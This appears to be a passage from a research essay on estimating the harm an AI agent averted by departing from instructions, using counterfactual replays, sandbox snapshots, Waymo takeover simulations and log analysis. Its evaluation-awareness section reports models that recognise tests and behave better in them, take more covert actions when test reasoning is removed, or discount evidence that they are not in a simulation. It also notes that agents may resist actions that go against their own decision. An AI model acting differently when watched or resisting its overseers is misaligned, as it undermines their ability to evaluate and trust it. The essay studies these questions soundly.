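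*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) reuses the environment's randomness but samples the agent's afresh. An ordinary world model, a learned simulator, predicts the consequences of an action from scratch. The paper's counterfactual world model is also given what actually happened, and predicts only what a different action would have changed. In the storage volume example, such a model would keep the real week's customer requests and predict which of them would have failed after a different action.

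If a simulator can supply pairs of outcomes with the same noise, the model can learn from them. Otherwise the researchers train an ordinary image-generating model and run it backwards to recover the noise behind an observed scene. They tested the second approach on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. When the model predicted the result of a different move, its errors in drawing the obstacles were about a quarter as large as those of an ordinary world model. Players trained with it hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary model, but results for the ordinary model varied so widely that a few bad training runs may explain much of the gap.

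The method works best when luck matters a lot but does not interact much with the action, as in the dinosaur game, where the same cacti arrive whatever the player does. It works less well for a deleted volume, because customers who cannot reach their records will call, complain or try again, and those reactions occur in only one branch.

### Why data cannot settle a same-noise verdict

All these methods assume a particular way in which noise produces outcomes, and more data may not show whether that assumption is correct. Two simulators for the storage example each draw one number between 0 and 1 per run and use it in both branches.

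| | Harm after deleting | Harm after skipping | Chance that compliance would have caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | Number below 0.6 | Number below 0.2 | 50% |
| Simulator B | Number below 0.6 | Number of 0.8 or more | 75% |

Both simulators give harm rates of 60% with deletion and 20% without it, so no experiment on the separate branches could distinguish them. But they give different answers about the real episode, which ended without harm. In simulator A, this means the random number was at least 0.2, and deletion would have caused harm in half of those cases. In simulator B, it means the number was below 0.8, and deletion would have caused harm in three quarters of them. Fresh randomness can only show that the probability lies between these two values. Sharing random numbers gave a single answer only because a programmer had chosen one of the possible mechanisms, perhaps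 without noticing.

Oberst and Sontag prove the same point for outcomes with more than two values. In their example, listing the outcomes in a different order changes the counterfactual result but no measurable probability. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes. With the rates in the storage example, the formula implies that the other action would have changed the outcome in anywhere from 40% to 80% of episodes.

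Gumbel-max sampling is one mechanism from this family, and choosing it is an assumption. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) notes that researchers generally impose counterfactual stability as an assumption, although experiments can verify it in one special class of models. In the storage example, if an investigator applies Gumbel-max directly to the outcome "harm or no harm", a departure that lowers the rate of harm can never cause harm that would not otherwise have occurred. This is the monotonicity assumption, which is false here, and it always gives the lower limit of 50%.

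Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, suggest choosing the mechanism that gives the least noisy estimates. This is sensible for measuring an average, which is the same under every valid mechanism. Kim and colleagues similarly prove that training with any causal model that fits the environment's probabilities leads to correct results on average. But the choice of mechanism can change the answer for a single episode, so neither argument supports a claim about one episode.

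The best reply is that some of the noise consists of physical facts, such as whether last night's backup ran. A frozen copy of the storage system carries that fact into both branches. The investigator does not have to infer whether the backup ran or assume how it works, and a colleague can check by opening the backup folder. Recorded events from outside are nearly as good. If customers asked for their records on Tuesday and Thursday, it is reasonable to assume that the first request would also have come on Tuesday in the compliance branch, though the second might have depended on how the first was handled.

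The agent's own random numbers are a harder case. If the sampling software used a stored seed, rerunning the same program gives an exact answer. But a different program could assign each token the same probability as the original did and still pick a different token from the same seed, which is why Beckers regards the generator as an implementation detail. It would be odd if an agent lost credit for saving the records because its provider had updated the sampling software. It therefore seems best to preserve the facts, reuse recorded outside events until the branches would affect them, and resample the agent's choices.

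The more the snapshot preserves, the less the answer depends on which mechanism the investigator assumes. Suppose the investigator finds that no backup ran, and that deletion then causes harm in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, no customer needs the records that week. If harm also occurs in 20% of departure runs, the chance that compliance would have caused harm in the original episode is between 87.5% and 100% under any assumed mechanism.

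## Whether harm in a sandbox stands for harm in the world

Preserving the facts of an episode makes the verdict more definite, but the verdict is still about what happens in a sandbox. It applies to the company's real storage system only if the restored state matches the original, the people and systems around the agent react as they would have in reality, and the outcome check measures the harm that matters.

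A replay can meet two of these conditions and fail the other. The sandbox may contain a perfect copy of every file while its simulated customers never phone to complain. Or the simulated people may react realistically while the outcome check counts the records as available because someone restored last week's copy, which lacks the latest orders. An investigator can check the state restored for the replay against the original log, but needs other evidence that the reactions are realistic, because no log exists of what would have happened if the agent had complied.

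### When a replay repeats its author's assumption

Suppose the investigator has no copy of the storage system and writes a small simulator instead. One line of the program marks the customer records as lost whenever the agent deletes the volume, so harm follows in 100 of 100 compliance runs. The investigator wrote that result into the program, so the runs, however many there are, give no evidence that deletion would cause loss in the real system. The circularity objection is that a replay cannot test whether deletion causes loss if the scenario's author has already decided that it does.

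The assumption is harder to spot when a language model simulates the storage service. In Anthropic's experiment on how often a model would stop attacking a real company, another model simulated the tools' replies. That was reasonable because Anthropic wanted to know what the tested model would do. But if the question is whether the records survive, the answer depends on what the simulating model writes, and it may report a permanent loss because that is a plausible reply.

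The objection fails when the harm comes from real software that nobody wrote for the replay. Kaya and colleagues ran their agents on five real databases, two of which could restore a dropped table. A simulator that treated every dropped table as gone would have shown permanent losses on all five. The objection also fails when the harm comes from a model that someone has tested independently. For example, an investigator could fit a model of customers' requests to last year's log and check its predictions against this year's.

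Using real software may remove only part of the problem. If the investigator installs a real database but invents the backup schedule, the schedule may still determine the outcome. The investigator can list every fact that the harm depends on, note whether each was copied from the live system, measured or guessed, and rerun the replay with different guesses. If harm follows under every plausible backup schedule, the result doesn't depend on which schedule the investigator guessed.

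Working through a hand-written scenario can usefully show its author what their assumptions imply. An author may know that the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and that nobody works at weekends, but not have noticed that a volume deleted on Friday afternoon can't be recovered on Monday morning. Discovering this is a good reason to change the company's procedures. It is weaker evidence that an agent prevented a loss, because the conclusion is only as reliable as those two assumptions.

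### Safeguards and long-term effects that the sandbox leaves out

Companies protect against risky actions with backups, reviewers and automatic checks. A sandbox that leaves out these safeguards usually makes a departure from instructions look more valuable than it was.

Suppose a payments agent refuses to pay a fake invoice because the supplier's bank details have changed. In a sandbox that contains only the agent and the payment system, paying it costs the company money in 90% of runs. But the real company has a finance officer who stops 60% of such payments, and its bank has a fraud check that stops 50%. Adding the officer to the sandbox lowers the loss rate to 36%. Adding both safeguards lowers it to 18% if they miss payments independently, but if the bank stops only payments that the officer would also have stopped, the rate stays at 36%. Refusing to pay loses nothing, so the averted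 harm is 90, 36 or 18 percentage points, depending on which safeguards the investigator includes and how much they overlap.

A safeguard in the sandbox should also fail as often as the real one does. If a simulated officer catches every fake, the agent's refusal will appear to have prevented no harm, even if a real officer would have missed some. Records of past fakes can help estimate how often officers miss them, although the records omit fakes that nobody discovered. Some safeguards, like the provider's backups in the PocketOS case, belong to other organizations, so the investigator may also have to ask suppliers about failure rates.

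A safeguard missing from the sandbox can also make a departure look worse, if that safeguard would have protected the departure branch. The storage company may have an alarm that warns staff when a disk is nearly full. If the sandbox lacks that alarm, skipping the volume seems to cause more outages than it really would.

A sandbox replay tends to understate the harm a departure averted because it leaves out long-term and social effects. Customers who lose their records may move to a competitor six months later, or a regulator may fine the company, but a replay that ends after a week records only the outage. A replay can also miss harm caused by the departure, since staff who cannot rely on an agent to follow instructions may start checking everything it does. The missing effects of obeying are probably larger than those of departing when obedience would destroy customer data, but they may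 not be when the instruction is trivial.

### Simulating crashes that safety drivers may have prevented

The closest real practice is in road tests of self-driving cars, where a safety driver takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Usually no crash follows, and the company wants to know whether there would have been one if the software had kept driving. The takeover corresponds to an agent's departure from instructions, and letting the software keep driving corresponds to compliance.

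*Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Google's test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times between September 2014 and November 2015. Google replayed these events in its simulator and concluded that the driver had prevented contact with another object in 13 of them. The software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and another driver's recklessness would have caused the other three. By this count, about four in five of the safety takeovers prevented no contact. They may still have been sensible, since a driver who waits until a crash is certain will often be too late.

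Google's project became the company Waymo, which later published a more detailed account. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a safety driver. It reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were collisions that had really happened, after the driver took over. The paper counts them by their simulated outcome because the simulation indicated that they would have been somewhat worse without the takeover.

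The simulation works in four steps:

1. The self-driving software receives the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and the simulator calculates where the car would have gone.
2. A program checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the other road user's recorded behavior.
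4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how severe the collision would have been.

Schwall and colleagues used the software version that had been driving the car at the time. Waymo had since improved its software by studying the same takeovers, so using the latest version could have misled them. Likewise, if the provider of an AI agent has updated the model since the departure, a replay with the new version tests a different agent.

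Schwall and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why the third step is necessary. A self-driving car begins to slow down because a pedestrian is standing near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, which leaves out the takeover, the self-driving car keeps slowing down and the car behind repeats its recorded motion and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

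Replaying recorded staff behavior would mislead an investigator in the same way. In the storage example, the staff went home on time because nothing was wrong. If the compliance branch replays that behavior, the records stay lost all evening, though in reality someone would probably have stayed to restore them.

In the simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact. This is consistent with Google's figure of 13 out of 69, because Schwall and colleagues counted every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those cases had to do with safety.

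They describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Some simulated collisions might not have happened, because the other driver might have reacted differently. Some cases where the simulation showed no contact might have ended in a collision, for example if the other driver had been distracted at the wrong moment. For simplicity, the published results use models that always give the same response to the same situation. If one driver in ten would have braked too late, such a model can still produce a safe outcome. The procedure also models people's reactions only where the paths overlap, so it could miss a crash caused by a reaction, such as a driver swerving into the next lane.

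The reasoning behind one of the simulated collisions is partly circular. Late at night, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle brakes to a complete stop and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. This result assumes that the other driver would not have swerved or braked. Schwall and colleagues had some grounds for this assumption, because the driving suggested severe impairment or fatigue, and they used the path that the driver had followed in the real event. But nobody knows how this driver would have reacted to a stationary car straight ahead.

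The simulations also leave out any further crash that the first one might cause. Schwall and colleagues checked police-reported crash data to see how much this might matter. In 99% of collisions between vehicles, and 95% of fatal ones, there was either no second collision or one no more severe than the first. An investigator who has to leave something out of a sandbox could look for similar data on how much it is likely to matter.

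This work predicts only a few seconds of driving. Schwall and colleagues consider it feasible to model how people avoid a collision over that time, but challenging to model their behavior for longer. The storage replay covers a week, during which customers and staff can react in far more ways than a driver who can brake or swerve.

### How well those simulations have held up

Waymo has tested parts of its simulations against reality. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that check, for example, whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does. It also reports a fair degree of uncertainty about how people, especially pedestrians, would have reacted to the car.

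*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a broader check of the simulator that Waymo uses for emergency situations. Before each launch of fully driverless operation, Waymo reproduces about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment.

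This is useful evidence about the car, but mannequins cannot react, so it does not test the models of other people. The criterion also accepts simulators that produce too many collisions. That is prudent for deciding whether a car is ready for the road, but a simulator with the same bias would overstate the harm an agent prevented by departing from its instructions. To measure averted harm, an investigator needs a sandbox that errs equally in both directions, or at least one whose errors are known.

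Waymo also repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with unchanged software, and the overall collision score usually varied by no more than 1.5%. This consistency does not show that the simulator models human driving accurately.

In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) later reported 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles without a safety driver, all observed on the road. They expect a company to rely less on simulation as such data accumulate. The earlier paper's 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles come to about eight per million, so the later rate is more than twice as high. But Waymo had changed its software and expanded to California by then, so the higher rate does not show that the simulations missed contacts. Even a fair comparison would test only the average rate, not whether the simulation was right about any one takeover.

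Outside researchers still criticize the field's methods. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares existing ways to test self-driving cars and finds that many fall short on effectiveness or validity. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how simulated drivers respond to the self-driving car. It calls these responses one of the main reasons to simulate traffic instead of replaying a recording, and finds that earlier benchmarks do not test them well enough.

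### Simulated customers and the outcome check

A sandbox for an AI agent needs people who write messages, complain and approve requests. Developers commonly have a language model play them, and these simulated people are easier to deal with than real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the necessary details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

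*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

In a replay, customers like these could bias the estimate of averted harm in either direction. A customer who supplies every order number at once makes obedience look safer by helping the agent rebuild lost records. If customers wait politely instead of complaining, staff discover the loss later, and obedience looks more dangerous. Subtracting the harm in one branch from the harm in the other doesn't remove the bias if customers have more to complain about in one of them.

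Simulated people are hard to make more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it more like their human participants, some features of its behavior improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably more realistic either. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for most runs and real people for a smaller set, to check whether the conclusions hold. A company could ask its own staff to play themselves in a few continuations.

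The same study also compared the benchmark's outcome check with the judgments of human customers. The check counts an agent as successful if the final database matches the expected one. Customers judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, for example when they are delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, but their judgments and the check clearly measured different things.

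For a departure, the investigator could show a sample of final states to people who would live with the consequences, without revealing which branch each came from, and ask whether they see any harm. If they often disagree with the outcome check's results, the investigator should revise the check before calculating any averted harm.

### Agents that suspect a test

The agent may also behave differently in a sandbox if it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. An agent that suspects a test might refuse a dangerous-looking instruction because refusal seems to be what the examiner wants, but follow the same instruction in real use.

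Many models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with downloadable weights. In each, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not establish that the models act on the difference.

Asking a model whether it is in a test gives limited evidence of whether it suspected one before being asked. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave models criminal instructions and asked whether they were in a test or in real use. GPT-5.2 refused the instructions, and it answered that it was in a test in seven of ten runs and was unsure in the other three. But some transcripts showed that models took the question itself as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had behaved well in the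 main experiment because they suspected a test. The paper also cites 2025 experiments by Needham and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that advanced models often recognize tests and behave better in them.

Experiments in which researchers altered a model's reasoning provide evidence that suspicion of being tested changes behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts that explicit reasoning about being tested can make models take fewer covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can make them take more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety benchmarks can therefore mislead. It also says that whether a model detects a test is a separate question from whether it changes its behavior as a result.

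These studies mostly concern misconduct, so applying them to well-meant departures from instructions is an inference. Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make an agent less careful. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the Claude models believed they were in a simulation and discounted evidence to the contrary.

If suspicion does make an agent depart more readily, it changes which departures the investigator gets to study. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 instructions, of which 100 would cause harm if it followed them, and that departing always prevents the harm. The figures are invented:

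| Setting | Departures from harmful instructions | Departures from harmless instructions | Share of departures that averted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Test, agent more careful only where it sees danger | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Test, agent more careful about everything | 80 | 240 | 25% |

Even if every replay behind this table were accurate, a company that relied on either test would expect the agent to prevent 80 harms per 1,000 instructions, when in real use it would prevent 30. The tests could also overstate or understate the share of departures that averted harm, depending on what kind of instruction the agent refuses only in tests.

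It is better to take departures from logs of real work, because the agent made the original decision under real conditions. The agent may still become suspicious during the replay, which would add to the bias from agents recognizing inserted actions.

A more realistic sandbox may not be enough to keep a model from suspecting a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task. Many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however good the sandbox is. To separate the two kinds of cue, the institute collected records of its own staff's work with a coding agent. A deletion on an ordinary company server should arouse less suspicion than a request to sabotage a laboratory, because agents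 already work on such servers.

An investigator can look for signs that the agent suspects a test by counting how often it mentions being tested, both in the sandbox and in real logs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model called Beam mentioned being evaluated about as often in safety tests as in real use, except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The report cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. A company can also compare how often its agent departs from similar instructions in the sandbox and at work, which would reveal a change in behavior even if the agent never mentions a test.

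## Why averted harm cannot be observed in deployment

A company might hope to check a replay the way people check a weather forecast, by waiting to see what happens. For a single departure this is impossible, because the live system never produces the outcome that the replay predicts. The argument has three premises:

1. Each real episode takes one path. The agent either complies or departs.
2. Nobody can run the other path afterwards, because the world has moved on.
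3. Carrying out a suspect instruction on purpose, to find out whether it causes harm, is usually unacceptable.

The first premise always holds, but the other two have exceptions when an action is reversible or little is at stake.

### Trying both actions in turn

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes the fundamental problem of causal inference as the impossibility of observing the same case both with and without an action. He adds that people may still have evidence about the outcome they did not see. For example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off seems to learn both outcomes for one room. Holland points out that this assumes the light responds in the same way whenever someone tries the switch, and that the first try does not change the room enough to affect the second.

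Deleting a storage volume breaks the second assumption, because once the only copy of some records is gone, nobody can see what would have happened if it had been kept. Keeping the volume first and deleting it later helps only a little. Suppose the agent skips the volume on Monday, staff delete it a week later, and nobody misses it. Deleting it on Monday might still have caused harm, because a backup may have run during that week, or the customers may have collected their records.

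Restoring the live servers to Monday's state would not solve this, because a restore cannot take back emails and payments that have already left the system. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) describes it for AI agents.

Some actions are easier to try out. When Microsoft was preparing to move to the cloud, its engineers did not always know who owned a server or whether anyone still used it. According to Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, they turned off relatively inactive servers and waited for complaints. About 15% of all machines turned out to be unused.

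A company could do the same with the skipped volume by disconnecting it for a month. If a customer asked for the records, staff would first try to restore them from a backup, then reconnect the volume if that failed. This comes close to observing what deletion would have caused, but the result applies to the month of the test rather than the week of the episode, and a disconnected volume still takes up space. A month without requests is also weak evidence that nobody needs the records, since Microsoft found that some machines were needed only for a few days a month or at busy times of the year.

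### Complying at random when little is at stake

Stripe, which processes online payments, gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. Once it has blocked a payment, it cannot see whether the payment would have been fraudulent. As a remedy, Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes letting through a random 5% of the payments with high scores. In his invented example, 100,000 payments have high scores, so 5,000 go through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 payments with high scores, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent.

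Manapat also describes a refinement that lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. The company can set a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud it allows on purpose.

A company could override an agent's objections in the same way. Suppose an agent declines 2,000 instructions a year to delete temporary files, all of which staff could recover within a day. Software picks 100 of these cases at random and deletes the files anyway. Somebody misses a deleted file in 12 of those cases, while leaving the files in place causes a problem in 2% of the other 1,900. Declining therefore lowers the rate of harm by about 10 percentage points.

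This is only an average, and Holland warns that an average may be irrelevant to the one case of interest if effects vary widely.

The method also stops working as the stakes rise. No responsible company would delete what may be the only copy of customer records in one case out of 20. If the company overrides only one objection in 100, each overridden case has to represent 100, and the estimate becomes very noisy; if it never overrides an objection, it learns nothing. Results for temporary files may not apply to customer databases. The third premise therefore holds for the departures that matter most.

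### A low harm rate has two explanations

When an agent prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that the harm would have happened. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, clinicians respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes may conclude that the model overestimated the risk.

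Here are two invented agents that each receive 1,000 instructions:

| | Useful agent | Needlessly disobedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed | 950 | 950 |
| Harm after following an instruction | 5 | 5 |
| Departures | 50 | 50 |
| Harm after departing | 0 | 0 |
| Harm if the agent had followed every instruction | 45 | 5 |

The logs contain only the first four rows, which are identical. A manager who sees harm in 0.5% of episodes could conclude either that the agent's objections are working or that they are pointless.

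A benchmark with answers fixed in advance can identify runs that avoided harm only because the agent gave up or refused unnecessarily. In one scenario of *SABER*, these made up 12.5% of runs.

Filling in the last row from the 950 instructions that the agent followed gives a wrong answer if the agent departs precisely when it has noticed a danger. Harm came after about 0.5% of those 950, and applying that rate to the other 50 would predict almost no harm from following them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and bail is a standard example. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have missed the court date or committed another crime, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

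A judge may also have noticed something that is not in the case file. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range instead of a single figure. A single figure requires two more assumptions, that among cases with the same recorded facts the decision is unrelated to the outcome, and that both decisions had some chance of occurring. An agent can easily break the first by reading customer names in a file when the log keeps only the file's name, and the second by refusing to delete any volume of a certain kind.

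Without such assumptions, all the log can establish is that the 50 departures averted somewhere between 0 and 50 harms.

### What reruns add to a log

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, provide the best evidence on how far saved states can narrow such a range. They ask what would happen if a company introduced a rule that refuses some of an agent's actions. They go through episodes recorded without the rule and sort them by what the rule would have done:

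- If it would have refused nothing, the recorded outcome stands.
- If it would have ended the episode, the company has to declare what a stop costs, because the log contains no stops.
- If it would have refused an action and let the agent try something else, the log does not show what comes next. The company needs similar recorded cases or a rerun from a snapshot, and otherwise has to accept a range.

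They tested two rules of the last kind on a coding agent in a sandbox. They counted harm as any action the agent carried out against the sandbox's written policy, such as changing files outside the permitted folders. They recorded 7,200 episodes with no rule in force. For each episode that a rule would have affected, they restored the state just before the rule would first have refused an action, refused that action, and let the agent continue. They fixed their predictions before looking at live runs of the same tasks with each rule switched on.

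| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

For the second rule, the log is enough to determine the outcomes of the 4,271 episodes with no refusal, of which 387 were harmful. It is also enough for another 92 episodes, where the first refusal comes at the last step, so nothing can follow it, and 23 of these were harmful. The outcomes of the remaining 2,837 episodes can't be determined from the log. If all of them ended in harm, the overall rate would be 45.1%. If the agent did nothing more after a refusal, only earlier harm would count, and the rate would be 10.0%. After the reruns, the researchers counted 730 of these episodes as harmful, which gives an overall rate of (387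 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

The company in this example would approve a rule only if it was confident that harm was at most 25% and that the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. It could not decide on either rule from the log alone. With the reruns, it would reject the first rule and approve the second, the same decisions it would make after the live runs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried deleting the refused actions from the log and keeping everything else. For the second rule, this gave a rate of 19.0%, 2.5 points from the live rate, compared with 0.7 points for the reruns. Editing the record of a departure would be a similar shortcut.

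Reruns can match the overall rates in live runs and still be wrong about individual episodes, because errors in different episodes can cancel out. A smaller experiment could compare reruns and live runs task by task because its software made the agent give the same output whenever it received the same input. The two agreed about harm in all but one of 1,200 tasks. This is only limited evidence that individual reruns are accurate, because the rule refused nothing in 715 of the tasks and harm was rare in the rest.

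"Live" here means a fresh run in the same sandbox, with no real customers. The results are good evidence that restoring a snapshot works, but not that the sandbox resembles a company. Live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted in all four comparisons of this kind, which may indicate a small systematic error.

### The assumptions behind those figures

The method assumes that only the rule changes. If the provider also updates the model, the old log comes from a different system. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 episodes, it reproduced none of the episodes.

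It also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the rule. In one test, a rule for ending episodes stopped 153 of 400 episodes when the agent did not know about it, and 181 of 400 when the researchers announced it in the prompt. A company that overrides objections at random could have the same problem, because an agent that finds out about the overrides may object more or less often.

For rules that end an episode, the company has to state what it assumes happens after the stop, and it cannot check that assumption against the log. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a stopped episode causes no later harm. Under one such rule, 372 of 1,000 episodes stopped before any harm, and the predicted harm rate was 3.9%. If more than about 16% of those stopped episodes had led to harm later, the rate would have been above 10%. A departure can also cause delayed harm, such as when a skipped volume fills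 the disk days later.

The log also has to record when each harm happened. Suppose a rule would have ended an episode at step 2, and the log records only that harm occurred at some point. The rule would have prevented harm at step 3 but not at step 1. In 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues counted 12 as harmful under the rule when they knew the timing, but had to allow for 37 when they did not. After adding a margin for chance, they could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with the timing and 15.9% without it. More episodes with the same gap in the log would not remove the ambiguity. In the storage example, if the log records only that customers lost access that week, nobody can tell whether the outage began before the agent skipped the volume.

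Finally, a restored episode has to continue as the live one would have. Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when an investigator starts afresh instead of restoring the episode. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent took over in the same workspace and caused harm in 11.5% of runs. When the second agent started the same tasks in a clean workspace, it caused harm in 17.8% of runs, because the first agent's changes were missing. When it started from a snapshot of the workspace as the first agent left it, the rate was just under 12%.

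Even a small restoration error can make certification impossible. If a share *m* of episodes needs rerunning, and the chance of harm in each rerun may be wrong by up to *γ*, the overall harm rate may be wrong by up to *m* × *γ*. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the true rate is below the company's limit by this amount or less, no procedure based on reruns can approve a safe rule more often than it might approve an unsafe one. For example, if the true rate is 22%, the limit is 25%, and half of the episodes need rerunning, an error of six percentage points per rerun is enough to prevent certification. More reruns do not help, because they all share the error.

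The condition is stricter for departures, because the investigator reruns every episode in both branches and the two errors can add up. In the storage example, the branches differ by 40 points. If each branch's result may be off by 20 points, the departure may have averted no harm.

The size of the error is hard to know. Zhao and colleagues checked the restored files but not everything else that could affect a run. In an earlier version of their procedure, they tried ten restorations to a later point in an episode, and none passed the check.

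### From a rule's refusals to an agent's own departures

Zhao and colleagues study refusals that a rule imposes from outside. They ask what a refusal would have changed in episodes where the agent acted, whereas someone who replays a departure usually starts with an episode where the agent held back and asks what acting would have changed.

An agent's departure from instructions is harder to replay than a rule's refusal, for two reasons. First, a rule is a known program, so the researchers could run it on the log and find every step at which it would refuse. Nobody has such a program for an agent's own judgement. Second, an agent can treat a refusal from outside as an ordinary event and try something else, but it may resist or undo an action that goes against its own decision. The accuracy of the reruns with a rule is therefore probably close to the best that a replay of departures could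 achieve.

An investigator still needs a state from just before the departure, a record of when harm occurred, and a limit on the restoration error. The comparison with live runs only partly carries over, because its equivalent is to override the agent's objections in new episodes. A company can do this freely in a sandbox, but in real work only when the stakes are low.

### What an operator can still do

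The first step is to save the state before each departure, although the software cannot predict when one will happen. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem because they wanted snapshots they could use for more than one rule. They saved the sandbox before every action that seemed risky enough for a rule to block. Each save took about three seconds, and the snapshots took up 61 megabytes per episode. A company could take a snapshot whenever an instruction calls for a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider, whether or not the agent objects. These snapshots may contain customer data, so the company would also have to decide who can open them and when to erase them.

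The log should contain at least the following:

| What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the step at which the agent departed from it | To know where to restore the episode |
| Everything the model read, its random seeds and the settings of the software that ran it | To reproduce the agent's decisions |
| Every tool's reply | To check the restored episode against the original |
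| The time at which each harm began | To exclude harm that came before the departure |

Software settings can strongly affect whether a model reproduces a recorded episode. Zhao and colleagues tested 99 recorded episodes, and the same model reproduced all of them with the original settings but only two after a change in how the hardware did the calculations.

An agent's records may meet legal requirements and still not be sufficient to assess a particular change. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic event logs in high-risk systems, starting in 2027 or 2028. Zhao and colleagues reviewed this law and laws in California and New York, and found no general test of whether an agent's records are sufficient for this.

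A company that lacks good snapshots can still report a range. The 50 departures, for example, averted between 0 and 50 harms. If staff later find that 20 of the volumes were empty, deleting them could not have destroyed any data, so the upper limit falls to 30. If faithful replays of eight other departures end in harm every time the agent complies, the lower limit rises to eight. The company should report "8 to 30" rather than the midpoint, 19, because there is no evidence that 19 is more likely than any other number in the range.

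Experts can help with the remaining cases. Hospital researchers already ask them to judge harm that may never have happened. In *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence*, four assessors independently scored how much harm each medication error could have caused, from 0 for none to 10 for death. They did not know which patients had received the new form of care. An error counted as clinically significant if its average score was at least 5. To assess a departure from instructions, a company could show experts the instruction and the state of the system, but not what the agent did or how the episode ended.

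Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* describes a panel of seven experts who reached near-complete consensus on 42 of 47 medication errors. Yet the panel's ratings of patient harm matched those of the original classifiers in only 25 cases, and when they differed, the panel usually gave the higher rating. A company could test its own experts on low-stakes cases in which it overrode the agent at random, because it knows what compliance led to in those cases. Experts who do badly on these easier cases should not decide the harder ones, though even experts who are accurate about temporary files may misjudge a customer database.

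### What no snapshot holds

A snapshot copies only the machines that the company controls, so an investigator has to model how customers, banks and the cloud provider's support staff would have reacted. Waymo's analysts did the same for other drivers when they simulated takeovers.

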